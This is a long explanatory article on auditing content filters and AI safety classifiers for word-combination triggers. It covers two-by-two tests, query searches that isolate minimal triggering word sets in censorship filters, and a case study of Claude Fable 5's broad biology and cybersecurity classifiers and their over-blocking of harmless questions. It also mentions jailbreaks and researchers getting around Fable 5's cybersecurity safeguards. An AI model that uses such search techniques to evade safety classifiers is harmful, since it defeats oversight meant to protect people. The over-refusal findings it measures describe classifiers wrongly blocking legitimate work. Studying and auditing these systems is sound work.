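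Two general models without this training got the contrast right in only 1 and 3 of the 120 quartets. They labeled most combinations "uncertain", which counted as a failure. The gap was much smaller when He and colleagues used the models' probabilities instead of their final labels. The contrast then had the right sign in 39 and 40 of the 60 quartets with an interaction, compared with 47 for JudiAct. JudiAct was trained on 288 quartets built the same way, so it may do worse on other material.

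The correct risk label also doesn't determine how the guard should respond. Both lifting requests call for a warning, one because the damage is visible and the other because the user should check the rest of the sling. A test that recorded only warnings would not distinguish between the two images.

### Edits that change too much

The two-by-two test assumes that the four versions differ only in the chosen words. Language models are convenient for writing these versions, but they often change other things too. *SEAHateCheck* cites earlier work in which unchecked model-written pairs subtly shifted the writer's intent.

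*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. It found that GPT-4o, when asked to change only the sentiment of a text, nearly always also corrected typing errors. Comparing the original text with the rewrite then mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of better spelling.

To solve this, the researchers have a model rewrite the text twice. If the original is negative, the model makes it positive and then makes that version negative again. The researchers compare the two rewrites, which both now have good spelling. But their proof that this works assumes that accidental changes don't interact with the intended one, which someone testing for interactions has little reason to assume. If sentiment matters more in well-spelled text, the method measures its effect in the tidied texts, not in the originals.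 Using a script to swap single words avoids the problem.

People should still read the resulting texts. Two annotators checked 120 of the *SameFact* pairs for five kinds of fault, and both found none in 105 of them. For HateCheck, five people labelled each text and could mark it as unrealistic. Röttger and colleagues discarded 22 texts because fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label, along with every other text from the same templates.

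Masking words can distort the contrast, as the placeholders discussed earlier can, because some guards react to the mask itself. *Omni-UBench* (2026) replaced all the harmful content in its test inputs with meaningless content. One small model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, still flagged 87% of the masked inputs on average, and GPT-4o-mini flagged 19% of the masked texts.

Word position can also distort the result. If the tester appends "school" to only one version, that version is longer and its earlier words are further from the end. Carriers with two fixed gaps prevent this because a word always fills each gap. To check whether word order matters, the tester can reverse the two words in half of the carriers, as in "The school is what we'll shoot on Friday".

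The result also depends on how the tester asks for a decision. In *SameFact*, GLM-4.7-Flash labelled an action as one to block in 0.6% of the safe situations and 59.4% of the unsafe ones. When it had to choose its own next step, it took the same action in 100% of the safe situations and 98.3% of the unsafe ones. An auditor should therefore test the decision that users receive, rather than ask a chatbot whether its own safety system would block a message.

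### Random variation and silent updates

Zhang and colleagues averaged out random variation between runs by having their chat models answer each prompt ten times and measuring the share of refusals. Repetition makes the result for one carrier more precise, but it doesn't show whether the result holds for other carriers. Chen and colleagues therefore count each pair once in their statistics, however many times they ran it.

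The classifier may also change during the test. For example, an auditor might submit the versions with one word or neither on Monday and the versions with both on Tuesday. If the operator lowers the threshold overnight, the flag rate for the versions with both words goes up, which looks like an interaction.

Changes of this kind are common in commercial language models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 access points over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes, mostly in open-weight models run by hosting companies, where users might expect stability. The model behind a fixed name can also change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) notes that Google has sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash since 8 October 2026. There is less evidence on how often moderation services change.

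Publishing a test can lead developers to change the system it tests. After an early version of the XSTest paper and other criticism, Meta removed the default instructions that had made Llama 2 refuse so often. Röttger and colleagues then had to report results with and without those instructions.

To guard against classifier updates during the audit, the auditor can submit the four versions of each message one after another, in random order. An update between two messages then affects all four versions of the later message. The update may still change the size of the contrast, so the auditor should also send a fixed set of control texts at the start, middle and end of the audit. Texts close to the threshold are best, because small changes to the classifier will alter their decisions.

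### Paraphrases as a measure of noise

Any change of wording, even a clean edit, may slightly shift a classifier's score, and this can add or remove a flag when the text is close to the threshold. Before attributing a changed decision to "shoot", the tester needs to know how often harmless rewording has the same effect.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, measured this for six guard models. They had a small language model paraphrase texts and then discard versions that it judged to have a different meaning. The table shows how many of the original texts had at least one paraphrase with the opposite label. The columns sort the originals by the guard's estimate of how likely they were to be safe:

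| Guard model | 0 to 0.25 (unsafe) | Between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

The difference between the first and last columns means that an auditor learns more from adding suspicious words to plainly harmless messages than from removing them from flagged ones. A flag that disappears after an edit is weak evidence about the edited word, because paraphrasing often removes flags too. If an edit causes a flag on a text that scored as clearly safe, the evidence is much stronger, because fewer than 1% of such texts changed label under any paraphrase.

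The high percentages overstate the noise from a single edit, since each text's label had several chances to change. If every paraphrase had a 10% chance of reversing the label, at least one of seven independent paraphrases would reverse it 52% of the time. Round figures such as 50% and 75% also suggest that the first column was calculated from few texts.

Some of the paraphrases probably also changed the meaning. In a separate test against human ratings, only 64% of the sentence pairs the filtering model accepted were close in meaning. Accepting only the pairs with the highest confidence scores raised this to 92%, but the model then found fewer than 7% of the genuine paraphrases. In one of Pinneri and Louizos' examples, "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" became "They should go back to their own country". The safety score fell from 0.50 to 0.02, but many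 readers would also find the second sentence more hostile.

An auditor can measure the noise in a two-by-two test by running it with pairs of neutral words. In the photography messages, "paint" and "office" could replace "shoot" and "school". If twenty such pairs gave contrasts between −4 and +4 points, a contrast of 52 would clearly stand out, but a contrast of 5 wouldn't.

An auditor who sees scores can also use paraphrases to judge how much to trust the result for one message. If rewording typically shifts the logit by 0.5 in either direction, the typical error of a contrast is twice that, or 1, so a contrast of 1.5 in one message could easily be noise. Averaging over 200 unrelated messages reduces the typical error to 1/√200, or about 0.07.

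### Choosing which pairs to test

Testing all 19,900 pairs from a list of 200 words in 200 carriers would need about four million queries, even if the auditor reused the results for single words. Those queries would take 45 hours at the rate limit for OpenAI's moderation service and 47 days at Perspective's. At the usual 5% significance level, the tests would also produce about 1,000 false alarms.

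It is more efficient to test in two stages:

1. Submit every pair in only ten carriers, along with the single words and the bare carriers. This takes about 201,000 queries, or a little over two hours at OpenAI's limit.
2. Select the 50 pairs with the largest positive or negative contrasts.
3. Test these in 200 new carriers, with all four versions of each. This takes another 40,000 queries, or 27 minutes.

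The carriers in the last step must be new because some pairs will have reached the top 50 by luck. With 50 pairs, the auditor should also use a stricter significance level, such as 0.05/50 = 0.001 for each pair. This widens the interval in the photography example from ±7 to about ±12 points, so the estimate of 52 is still far from zero.

A small first stage reliably finds only strong interactions. If a pair causes a flag in 61% of carriers, testing ten carriers will almost certainly reveal it. If it causes a flag in only 5%, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten will be flagged.

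The auditor can also shorten the list beforehand by drawing candidates from harmless texts that the classifier has already flagged, the words marked in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, and the vocabulary table from Zhang and colleagues. Attribution scores for pairs are another possible source. To find words that cancel a flag, the auditor can start with a trigger word such as "kill" and combine it with words from its harmless uses, such as "process" or "weeds".

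### Does it respond, and should it?

A contrast of 52 points shows that the classifier responds to "shoot" and "school" together. Whether it should depends on what the messages mean and what the operator's policy forbids. *HaloGuard 1.0* includes harmless twins in its training data to make a classifier respond to combinations.

Suppose reviewers read the photographers' messages in full and find every version harmless. The correct contrast is then zero, and all 122 flags on messages with both words are false positives. If the carriers were instead anonymous one-line posts that don't mention photography, the reviewers might decide that 110 of the 122 should be flagged. The measured contrast is 52 points in both cases, but in the second it mostly reflects correct flags.

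The auditor therefore needs labels for all four versions of each text, and should compare each label with the classifier's decision. Comparing only the contrasts would miss the errors in the 30 JudiAct quartets that have the right contrast but wrong labels. Comparing only flag rates can also miss errors, since a classifier can flag the right number of texts but the wrong ones.

Mistakes in the labels also matter, because a correct flag counts as an error if a harmful text is labelled harmless. *DDOR* (2026), which describes a method for generating tests of excessive refusal, measured how often automatic checks let harmful prompts through as safe. The rate was 2.53% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.09% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.51% for the two combined. The combination also rejected more safe prompts, but this matters less because the auditor can write new ones.

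Some texts have no agreed label. HateCheck, for example, leaves out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. An auditor can still use such texts to measure how a classifier responds, since the contrast doesn't depend on the labels, but has to leave them out when counting the classifier's errors.

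## Finding the smallest combination that triggers a block

A two-by-two test requires two suspected words. The writer of a blocked message may not suspect any particular words, and even a short message contains many possible pairs. But if a tester can submit altered versions of the message, a search can often find a responsible combination in a few dozen queries. Researchers developed this search for Chinese chat filters, whose rules are literally combinations of words.

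### Filters that list combinations

WeChat's filter blocks a message if every component of a blacklisted combination appears in it, as Xiong and Knockel (2019) explain in *An Efficient Method to Determine which Combination of Keywords Triggered Automatic Filtering*. In an example from Techdirt's *China's Precision Censorship Machine Allows Some Controversial Keywords* (2017), "Mainland China", "Wang Quanzhang's Wife" and "Harassment on Relatives" each got through alone, but a message with all three did not.

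Blocking combinations of words lets a censor target a subject without blocking every mention of a name, but it still blocks neutral messages. According to the South China Morning Post's *How WeChat censored even neutral messages about the coronavirus in China*, one blocked combination was "centralised quarantine and Wuhan lockdown", which referred to official policies that news media accessible in mainland China had reported.

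*One App, Two Systems* (2016), a report by Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, found that WeChat didn't tell senders when it blocked a message. To detect blocks, the researchers sent messages from an account registered in China and checked whether accounts registered elsewhere received them.

In a rule like WeChat's, the components can appear anywhere in the message and in any order. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) gives the example of "Xi", "Jinping" and "gif". Such a rule blocks "gif of Xi Jinping" as well as "Xi Jinping gif", but allows "Xi gif". Other systems may require a fixed order, so a tester should also try the components in reverse.

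### From a news article to a few words

To discover WeChat's rules, researchers sent potentially sensitive news articles through the app. If the filter blocked an article, they sent more messages to find out which combination had triggered the block. This became more difficult as platforms made new accounts harder to register. Xiong and Knockel analysed the algorithm researchers had been using for this, found what they call "subtle flaws", and designed a replacement that needs 10.3% as many messages on average. Lantern, a database of machine-written summaries of censorship research, gives the averages as 342.72 messages per article for the old algorithm and 35.47 for the new one.

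According to Lantern, one of the flaws made the old algorithm miss components that occurred more than once. Suppose an article contains "shoot" once and "school" twice, and the filter blocks it only if both words are present. A tester who deletes the first "school" finds that the article is still blocked. If the tester puts it back and deletes the second, the article is still blocked, so neither copy seems to matter. Leave-one-out attribution has the same weakness. The tester can avoid it by making each deletion permanent if the block remains. Once the first "school" is gone, deleting the second lifts the block.

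The new algorithm uses ideas from group testing, a technique for finding a few positive cases among many samples. A laboratory can mix blood from many people, test the mixture, and clear everyone at once if the result is negative. The technique needs some adjustment for a combination filter, because a component may have no effect unless the others are present.

### Searching by prefixes

Take this harmless message of 16 words:

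"We will shoot the team photos on Friday near the school if the weather stays dry"

Suppose a filter blocks a sixteen-word message because it contains both "shoot", the third word, and "school", the eleventh. Cutting the message in half and continuing with whichever half is still blocked won't find this pair. The two words fall in different halves, so the filter allows both, leaving no blocked half to search.

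The solution is to look for the shortest blocked prefix, meaning the shortest opening part of the message that the filter still blocks. Here it ends at word 11, because "school" completes the combination. The tester keeps that word and looks for the shortest prefix that is blocked together with it:

| Query | Words submitted | Blocked? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | No | The prefix must be longer than 8 words |
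| 2 | 1–12 | Yes | It has at most 12 |
| 3 | 1–10 | No | It has 11 or 12 |
| 4 | 1–11 | Yes | It ends at word 11, "school" |
| 5 | 11 | No | "School" needs at least one other word |
| 6 | 1–5 and 11 | Yes | The last missing word is among the first five |
| 7 | 1–2 and 11 | No | It is word 3, 4 or 5 |
| 8 | 1–3 and 11 | Yes | It is word 3, "shoot" |
| 9 | 3 and 11 | Yes | The two words are enough |

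If the classifier had not blocked the last query, the tester would have kept both words and searched words 1 and 2 for a third component.

The result is a minimal triggering set, a set of words that causes a flag but no longer does if any one word is removed. Query 5 showed that "school" alone does not cause a flag. Query 3 showed the same for "shoot", because the filter allowed the first ten words, which include "shoot".

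Each search halves the remaining range at every step, so it takes about log₂ n queries for a message of n words. For k components, the total is roughly

k × log₂ n,

plus one query after each component to check whether the words found so far are enough. Three components in a text of 1,000 words take about 3 × 10 + 3 = 33 queries. Leave-one-out would take 1,001, and SPEX about 43,000, although SPEX also estimates how large the interactions are.

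No method that relies on yes-or-no answers could do much better. Sixteen words form 120 pairs, and six answers can distinguish only 64 possibilities, so even a tester who knew that exactly two words were responsible might need seven queries.

### Words and parts of words

Filters don't always match whole words. In 2022, a journalist discovered that Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, censored searches for "potato". Citizen Lab found that the filter was matching the first three letters, "pot", a slang term for marijuana. The block was unrelated to Justin Trudeau's Chinese nickname, "little potato", although Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had recently had a heated public conversation with Xi Jinping. Weibo also restricted searches for the musical artist DoughBoy, because the name contains "ghB", and GHB is an illegal drug.

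Citizen Lab's version of the search works on characters. It finds the last character of a component, then the first, and then searches the text before that last character, so that it can find components that overlap. In "Xi Jinpingif", for example, "Jinping" and "gif" share a "g". A search that removed all of "gif" would leave "Xi Jinpin" and miss "Jinping".

When a tester joins components into a new query, the components may accidentally form another forbidden word. To prevent this, Citizen Lab inserts a separator between them, usually a rare symbol unlikely to be on any list. On Bing, the result could depend on the choice of separator.

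### When an extra word lifts the block

The search assumes that adding words never removes a block. If the filter blocks the first twelve words, for example, it must also block every longer prefix. The filter then switches from allowing to blocking at a single prefix length, which binary search will find.

Some keyword filters violate this assumption. Knockel and Ruan (2021), in *Measuring QQMail's automated email censorship in China*, tested a popular Chinese email service. They sent emails to nonexistent accounts, since QQMail's server still indicated whether it would block the content. They found 173 blocked combinations, many of which had exceptions. An online *Paper summary* of their work reports, for example, that QQMail blocked emails containing both "Xi Jinping" and "restore monarchy", but let them through if "group messaging machine" also appeared.

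Knockel and Ruan call such exceptions extenuating combinations. They found 43, and up to 38 of them applied to a single blocked combination. Some were addresses of link-shortening services. Others were politically sensitive themselves, such as the name of the banned religious movement Falun Gong, written in traditional characters. The researchers considered several explanations, including a programming mistake, but found none fully convincing.

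Exceptions can cause the search to return too many words. Suppose the search has already kept one word of a combination, and the next cut removes an extenuating word, which activates a different combination elsewhere in the text. The search then finds the new combination, but the word it kept earlier stays in the result. Knockel and Ruan solved this by rerunning the search on its own output until the output stopped changing.

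Trained classifiers create a harder problem, because context often makes a word harmless. Here is another message of 16 words:

"After the software froze I had to kill the process, then shoot the school photos alone"

Suppose a classifier flags "kill" unless "process" is also present, and flags "shoot" together with "school". It flags a message containing all four words because of "shoot" and "school". To find the shortest flagged prefix, the tester starts with the first eight words, which end in "kill" and don't include "process". The classifier flags them, so the shortest flagged prefix has at most eight words. Three more queries narrow the search to "kill", and a fifth confirms that the classifier flags "kill" alone.

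The word "kill" is a minimal triggering set, but it has nothing to do with why the message was flagged. Running the search again won't help, because a single word can't be reduced further. To detect the mistake, the tester has to delete "kill" from the full message. The message is still flagged, so the search has to continue without that word.

A slower method stays closer to the original message. The tester deletes one word at a time and keeps each deletion if the message is still flagged. Deleting from left to right takes 16 queries and leaves "shoot" and "school". But the order of deletion can matter here too. If the tester deletes "process" first and "shoot" second, "kill" keeps the message flagged and again ends up as the only word left.

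Citizen Lab encountered similar problems on Bing. In China, Bing's filter restricted the results for "89 Tiananmen" and "1989 Tiananmen" in Chinese, but not for "989 Tiananmen", so adding a digit could either lift or restore the restriction. Bing also had a stricter filter that blocked all results. Citizen Lab's search for the smallest combinations that triggered this filter returned four that made little sense. One consisted of "you" three times and an obscene phrase that began with "your". Citizen Lab suspects that a machine learning classifier for pornographic searches was responsible.

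We would expect this result from a classifier that adds up weak evidence. If an obscene phrase scores just below the threshold, a few ordinary words may be enough to push it over, and the search will report them as part of the set. The set is still minimal, but calling it a rule would be misleading.

The search also submits fragments such as "We will shoot school". Unlike a keyword filter, a trained classifier may treat these differently from other text, so testers should check the final set of words in complete sentences, replacing the removed words with neutral ones.

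### Several combinations in one message

A message can contain more than one minimal triggering set. Suppose a filter lists two combinations, "shoot" with "school" and "shoot" with "children", and blocks this message:

"We'll shoot the school play with forty children on stage"

Either pair is enough to cause the block. To lift it, the writer has to break up both pairs. The table shows what four selections of words can do:

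| Words | Enough to cause the block? | Does deleting them lift it? |
|---|---|---|
| "shoot" | No | Yes |
| "school" | No | No |
| "shoot", "school" | Yes | Yes |
| "school", "children" | No | Yes |

A set of words is sufficient if those words alone cause the block. A word is necessary in this message if removing it lifts the block. "Shoot" is necessary but not sufficient. If the two combinations had no word in common, no single word would be necessary, because deleting all of one combination would still leave the other to trigger the block.

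If adding words never removes a block, a deletion lifts the block exactly when it removes at least one word from every minimal triggering set. Knowing only one of these sets is therefore not enough to tell which deletion will work.

The prefix search returns the combination whose last word appears earliest in the text, here "shoot" and "school". Running it from the end of the message finds "shoot" and "children". If the two directions give different results, the message contains at least two such combinations, but agreement doesn't prove that there is only one.

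To find all the smallest sets of words that trigger the block, the tester deletes the words of the known set, "shoot" and "school", one at a time. If "shoot" is deleted, the filter allows the message, so every triggering set must contain "shoot". If "school" is deleted, the filter still blocks the message, and a new search finds the set "shoot" and "children". If both "school" and "children" are deleted, the filter allows the message, so there are no more sets to find.

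Lantern's summary of research on Chinese fan communities describes a writer who was blocked from posting a 4,000-word work. Each half was blocked too, but when the writer divided the work into thirds, all three parts went through. The writer suspected that the algorithm was learning to recognize the text, and stopped testing. A fixed filter could produce the same pattern if each half contained a complete combination and the cuts between the thirds split both combinations.

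Trained classifiers can have far more triggering sets. Suppose an additive classifier gives a message a logit of −2.5 without its ten mildly alarming words, each of those words adds 1, and the classifier flags anything above 0. Any three of the ten words are then enough to trigger a flag, so there are 120 minimal triggering sets. The prefix search will return the first three words, although each of the other seven adds just as much to the logit. If the writer deletes only those three, the message will still be flagged. The writer has to delete eight of the ten to avoid the flag.

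### When the same text gets different answers

A single wrong answer can send the search in the wrong direction. If each of the nine queries in the photography example had an independent 5% chance of a wrong answer, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. The tester can repeat every query and go with the majority:

| Repetitions of each query | Total queries | Chance of at least one wrong step |
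|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 37% |
| 3 | 27 | 6% |
| 5 | 45 | 1% |

Repeating a query helps only if the errors are independent. A service that stores its answers will return the same mistake each time. Citizen Lab suspected that some inconsistent results came from servers with slightly different blocklists. If so, queries sent in quick succession may all reach the same server and get the same wrong answer.

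After Citizen Lab's program finds a combination, it waits an hour and runs the search again on the words it found, then does this once more. If the result changes to a smaller combination, the program starts over with that one. If it changes in any other way, the program gives up.

Testers also sometimes have to wait between queries. QQMail temporarily banned testers who sent messages too often, so Knockel and Ruan sent one every 30 seconds. The filter scanned the first 102,400 bytes of an email, or about 34,000 Chinese characters. Narrowing that range to one character by repeated halving takes about 15 queries, so finding one end of one component took between seven and eight minutes.

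Some texts close to the threshold have no definite verdict. If a classifier flags a prefix in half of all runs, more repetitions will only confirm that rate. The tester should then report the flag rate for the final set of words and for the same set with each word removed in turn. If the classifier flags the two words together in 19 of 20 runs, and never flags either word alone in 20 runs each, that is convincing evidence that the combination triggers the block, even if some earlier steps were uncertain.

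### Anchors

For a trained classifier, knowing whether a few words cause a flag in most contexts is often more useful than knowing whether they do so alone. Anchors, a method that Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2018, searches for such words. It keeps some words of the text fixed, randomly replaces others, and measures how often the classifier's decision stays the same, which is called the precision. If the precision is high enough, typically at least 95%, the fixed words are an anchor.

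Here are invented results for the message about team photos, with 1,000 altered versions in each row:

| Words kept fixed | Versions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2% |
| "shoot" | 60 | 6% |
| "school" | 50 | 5% |
| "shoot" and "school" | 970 | 97% |

The two words form an anchor only together. Keeping the whole message fixed would give 100% precision but explain nothing, so the method searches for short anchors that apply to many texts. An anchor's coverage is the share of texts it applies to.

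Anchors builds its candidates up from single words, which can be a weakness if a classifier responds only to combinations. In the table, "shoot" alone barely raises the flag rate, so the method might discard it before trying it with "school". Anchors reduces this risk by keeping several candidates at each stage. The prefix search avoids it by starting from the complete message, which already contains all the necessary words.

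The precision also depends on where the replacements come from. Replacements from news reports may produce altered versions that describe violence at a school, while those from a photographers' forum may add words such as "camera" and "portrait" that stop the classifier from flagging many of them. An anchor for one kind of text may therefore fail for another.

An anchor also doesn't show which deletion would lift a flag. If either of two words in a message is enough to trigger the flag, each is an anchor by itself, but deleting only one leaves the flag in place. The tester still has to delete words from the original message and check whether the flag lifts.

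An operator investigating a wrongful block can use the anchor to look for others of the same kind. Suppose its logs contain 2,000 messages with both "shoot" and "school", and the classifier flagged 1,600 of them. That is 80%, compared with 97% for the altered versions, so the random replacements didn't represent real messages very well. If reviewers read 100 of the flagged messages and find 70 harmless, the operator can estimate that the combination caused or accompanied about 1,120 false positives.

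## What blocked users are told, and the case of Claude Fable 5

An operator can search its logs for the words that caused a wrongful block, but the user usually gets a short notice and has to guess. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers flagged so many harmless requests that users began to publish their guesses, often blaming a single word.

### "Cancer" and "hello!"

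Fable 5 came out on 9 June. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organizations, but with stricter safeguards. Its classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a rival model. At launch, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered the requests they flagged. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened and estimated that it would affect fewer than 5% of sessions. In the announcement, it also warned that most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus 4.8 for the time being.

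Complaints followed within a day. Claburn (2026) collected several in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, an article for the technology news site The Register. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, wrote on X that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, filed issue 66657 in the public bug tracker for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Famulare reported that nearly every session switched to Opus at the first message, including one where the only typed word was "hello!".

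If a classifier covers biology in general, a question about cancer may trigger it whichever word the writer chooses. A tester could check whether the word or the topic is responsible by replacing "cancer" with "malignant tumour", and by using "cancer" in sentences about star signs or the Tropic of Cancer. The post that Claburn quotes contains no such comparison.

Other guesses were wrong. Osmani, in *Notes on Anthropic's Fable 5*, thought that the letters "bio" anywhere in a text triggered a switch to Opus, but the example given, "dependency", doesn't contain those letters. Osmani also lists harmless requests that went to Opus, including "What is a cell?" and a question about the model's favourite lobe-finned fish.

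Some decisions also changed quickly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered a switch the day after launch but got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. Anthropic may have updated the classifier in between, or the decision may vary between runs.

### What the classifier may have read besides "hello!"

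Famulare pointed out that the session contained no files or code from the project. According to *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a blog post by the software company Hyrax, Famulare saw the switch in six sessions in a row and concluded that the classifier was reacting to text that Claude Code adds to every request. This text includes Claude Code's standing instructions, descriptions of its tools, and the names of connected MCP servers, which are outside programs and data sources that the model can use. One of Famulare's servers was called "IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease_Historic_Projections".

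An additive classifier could produce this result. Suppose the standing instructions have a logit of −3, the server names add 4, and "hello!", the only word the user typed, adds nothing. The total is 1, so a classifier with a threshold of 0 flags the request.

The explanation is plausible, and Anthropic confirms that a block can come from content the user didn't type. But neither Claburn nor Hyrax reports that Anthropic confirmed it in this case, so nobody has publicly established the cause. Famulare could test it by renaming the servers "Server 1", "Server 2" and so on, sending "hello!" again, and alternating several times between the old and new names in case the classifier changes or gives inconsistent answers. If only the old names led to a switch, they contributed to it. Renaming the servers one at a time would then show whether one name is enough to cause the switch or it takes a combination.

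Accounts also differ on whether users could see the switch. Famulare called it silent, and Hyrax writes that Claude Code gave no notice, although Anthropic had promised one.

### The MMLU probe

A more systematic test used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes how a tester sent Fable 5 the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects through Claude Code, with an instruction to reply with only a letter. These are the numbers of blocked questions:

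| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them. The 36% depends on the choice of subjects, so it isn't an estimate of how often users get blocked. None of the 45 harmless questions from mathematics, philosophy and econometrics were blocked, but the true block rate for such questions could still be as high as 6%.

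Only four questions in school biology and virology got through, all of them in virology. The write-up emphasizes this difference, but it may be due to chance. If both subjects had the same underlying pass rate, all four would fall in the same subject about one time in ten.

The contrast between biology and mathematics is far too large to be chance. It suggests that the classifier responded to the topic, but it doesn't show which words led to the blocks. One blocked question was about a population of giraffes in which a change in the environment favours the tallest, and another was about how many phases can exist in equilibrium in a mixture of three components. Neither contains an obviously alarming word, which counts against a short list of trigger words. But the classifier could add up small contributions from many ordinary science words, or react to combinations such as "population" and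 "environment". Either would produce much the same table.

A two-by-two test on many such questions could distinguish between the possibilities, for example by replacing "giraffes" with "companies" and "environment" with "law". If each replacement lifted the block on its own, the question needed both original words to cross the threshold.

The probe also gives weak evidence about what caused the block in the "hello!" report. It ran through Claude Code, and 77 of its 120 questions were not blocked, so the tool's standing instructions can't have been enough to trigger a block in that setup. Something particular to Famulare's sessions, such as the server names, is therefore a more likely cause, although the instructions or the classifier may have differed between the two tests.

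Other testers ran into the same restrictions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports two scores for Fable 5 on *GPQA Diamond*, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored 93.18% when Opus answered the questions it refused, but 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The difference comes from refused questions that Opus got right, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37.6% of the set.

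### A broad classifier by design

Two months later, Anthropic said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It feared that Fable 5 could help someone develop a biological weapon, and dangerous requests can look like ordinary research. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

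The school biology questions blocked in the MMLU probe are still false positives, because they are harmless. But blocking them isn't evidence that the classifier misread them, since its developers wanted it to block nearly everything in the field. Such a policy would explain the high block rate for introductory biology, which puzzled the tester.

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the requests it blocks even though they are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that some users will find jailbreaks, which are ways to trick a classifier, and that many of these shift the classifier's boundary only slightly. If the boundary is set well within the range of harmless requests, a small shift still doesn't let dangerous ones through.

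The classifiers have changed several times since June:

1. On 12 June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 after the US government placed export controls on it. Amazon researchers had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. The model returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier, which blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests.
2. In early August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. Its staff rewrote the classifier's written rules with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts, produced new training data from the rules and retrained it. In the company's tests, biology-related switches fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now mostly go through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus.
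3. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of Claude Code can expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Vetted scientists can apply for a separate programme that gives them Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions on biology.

Osmani suspected that the export-control review had made the filters oversensitive. That may be true of some programming requests, but the biology classifier was already this broad on the first day.

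The August announcement applies the 85% to all biology-related switches, whereas the September one applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the classifier still sends professional research to Opus, the figure could be higher for the elementary requests than for all biology-related switches, so it would be surprising if both were exactly 85%. Part of the 60% comes from a change of policy, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to search for software vulnerabilities and Fable 5 was not. A classifier would block less under a more permissive policy even if its accuracy had not changed.

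### What the notice contains

Programs that use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API now receive a policy category with most refusals. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five: cybersecurity, biology, development of competing AI models, extraction of the model's reasoning, and general harms. The category comes with a short explanation that adds little to its name, for example that the request "could enable cyber harm". If a refusal doesn't fit any category, both the category and the explanation are left empty.

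The notice doesn't identify the part of the input that caused the flag, so users in longer conversations may wrongly blame the wording of a later message. In Anthropic's apps, the model selector stays on Opus after a switch. A user who returns to Fable 5 and asks something harmless may get blocked again, because the original request is still part of the conversation. Developers can also be misled, because once a conversation has fallen back to another model, Anthropic's servers may send later messages to that model for about an hour without trying Fable 5 first.

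The documentation is much more specific about reasoning extraction. It lists typical causes of a refusal, such as asking the model to fill in a "scratchpad" section before it answers, and reminds developers to check their standing instructions and tool descriptions, so they can find and fix the cause. The description of the biology category mentions "dangerous lab methods" and warns that legitimate work can also trigger a flag.

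### Five ways to explain a block

An explanation should help the writer predict what the classifier will do next. The earlier invented test on photographers' messages has 800 decisions to predict, 200 for each combination of "shoot" and "school". The classifier flags 122 texts with both words, 10 with only "shoot", 12 with only "school" and 4 with neither.

A photographer whose message "We'll shoot the school on Friday" was among the 122 might receive any of these explanations:

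| Explanation | Example | What the photographer might predict | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Your message was blocked" | Other messages will get through | 652 of 800 (82%) |
| Highlighted word | "shoot" | Messages with "shoot" get blocked | 516 of 800 (65%) |
| Minimal triggering set | "shoot" and "school" | Messages with both words get blocked | 696 of 800 (87%) |
| Policy category | "Violence" | Depends on the reader | – |
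| Nearby allowed version | "We'll film the school on Friday" | "Film" is safer than "shoot" | – |
| Written reason | "This announces an attack on a school" | Depends on the reader | – |

The highlighted word leads to worse predictions than no explanation, because "shoot" is usually harmless without "school". The triggering set does better, but it still gives the wrong prediction for the 78 messages that contain both words and are not blocked. The figures depend on the mix of texts. In a forum where almost every message mentions a school, highlighting "shoot" would work well.

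If both words are highlighted with equal shares, the photographer still can't tell whether to delete one or both. The notice would have to state that the classifier blocks only when both words appear together.

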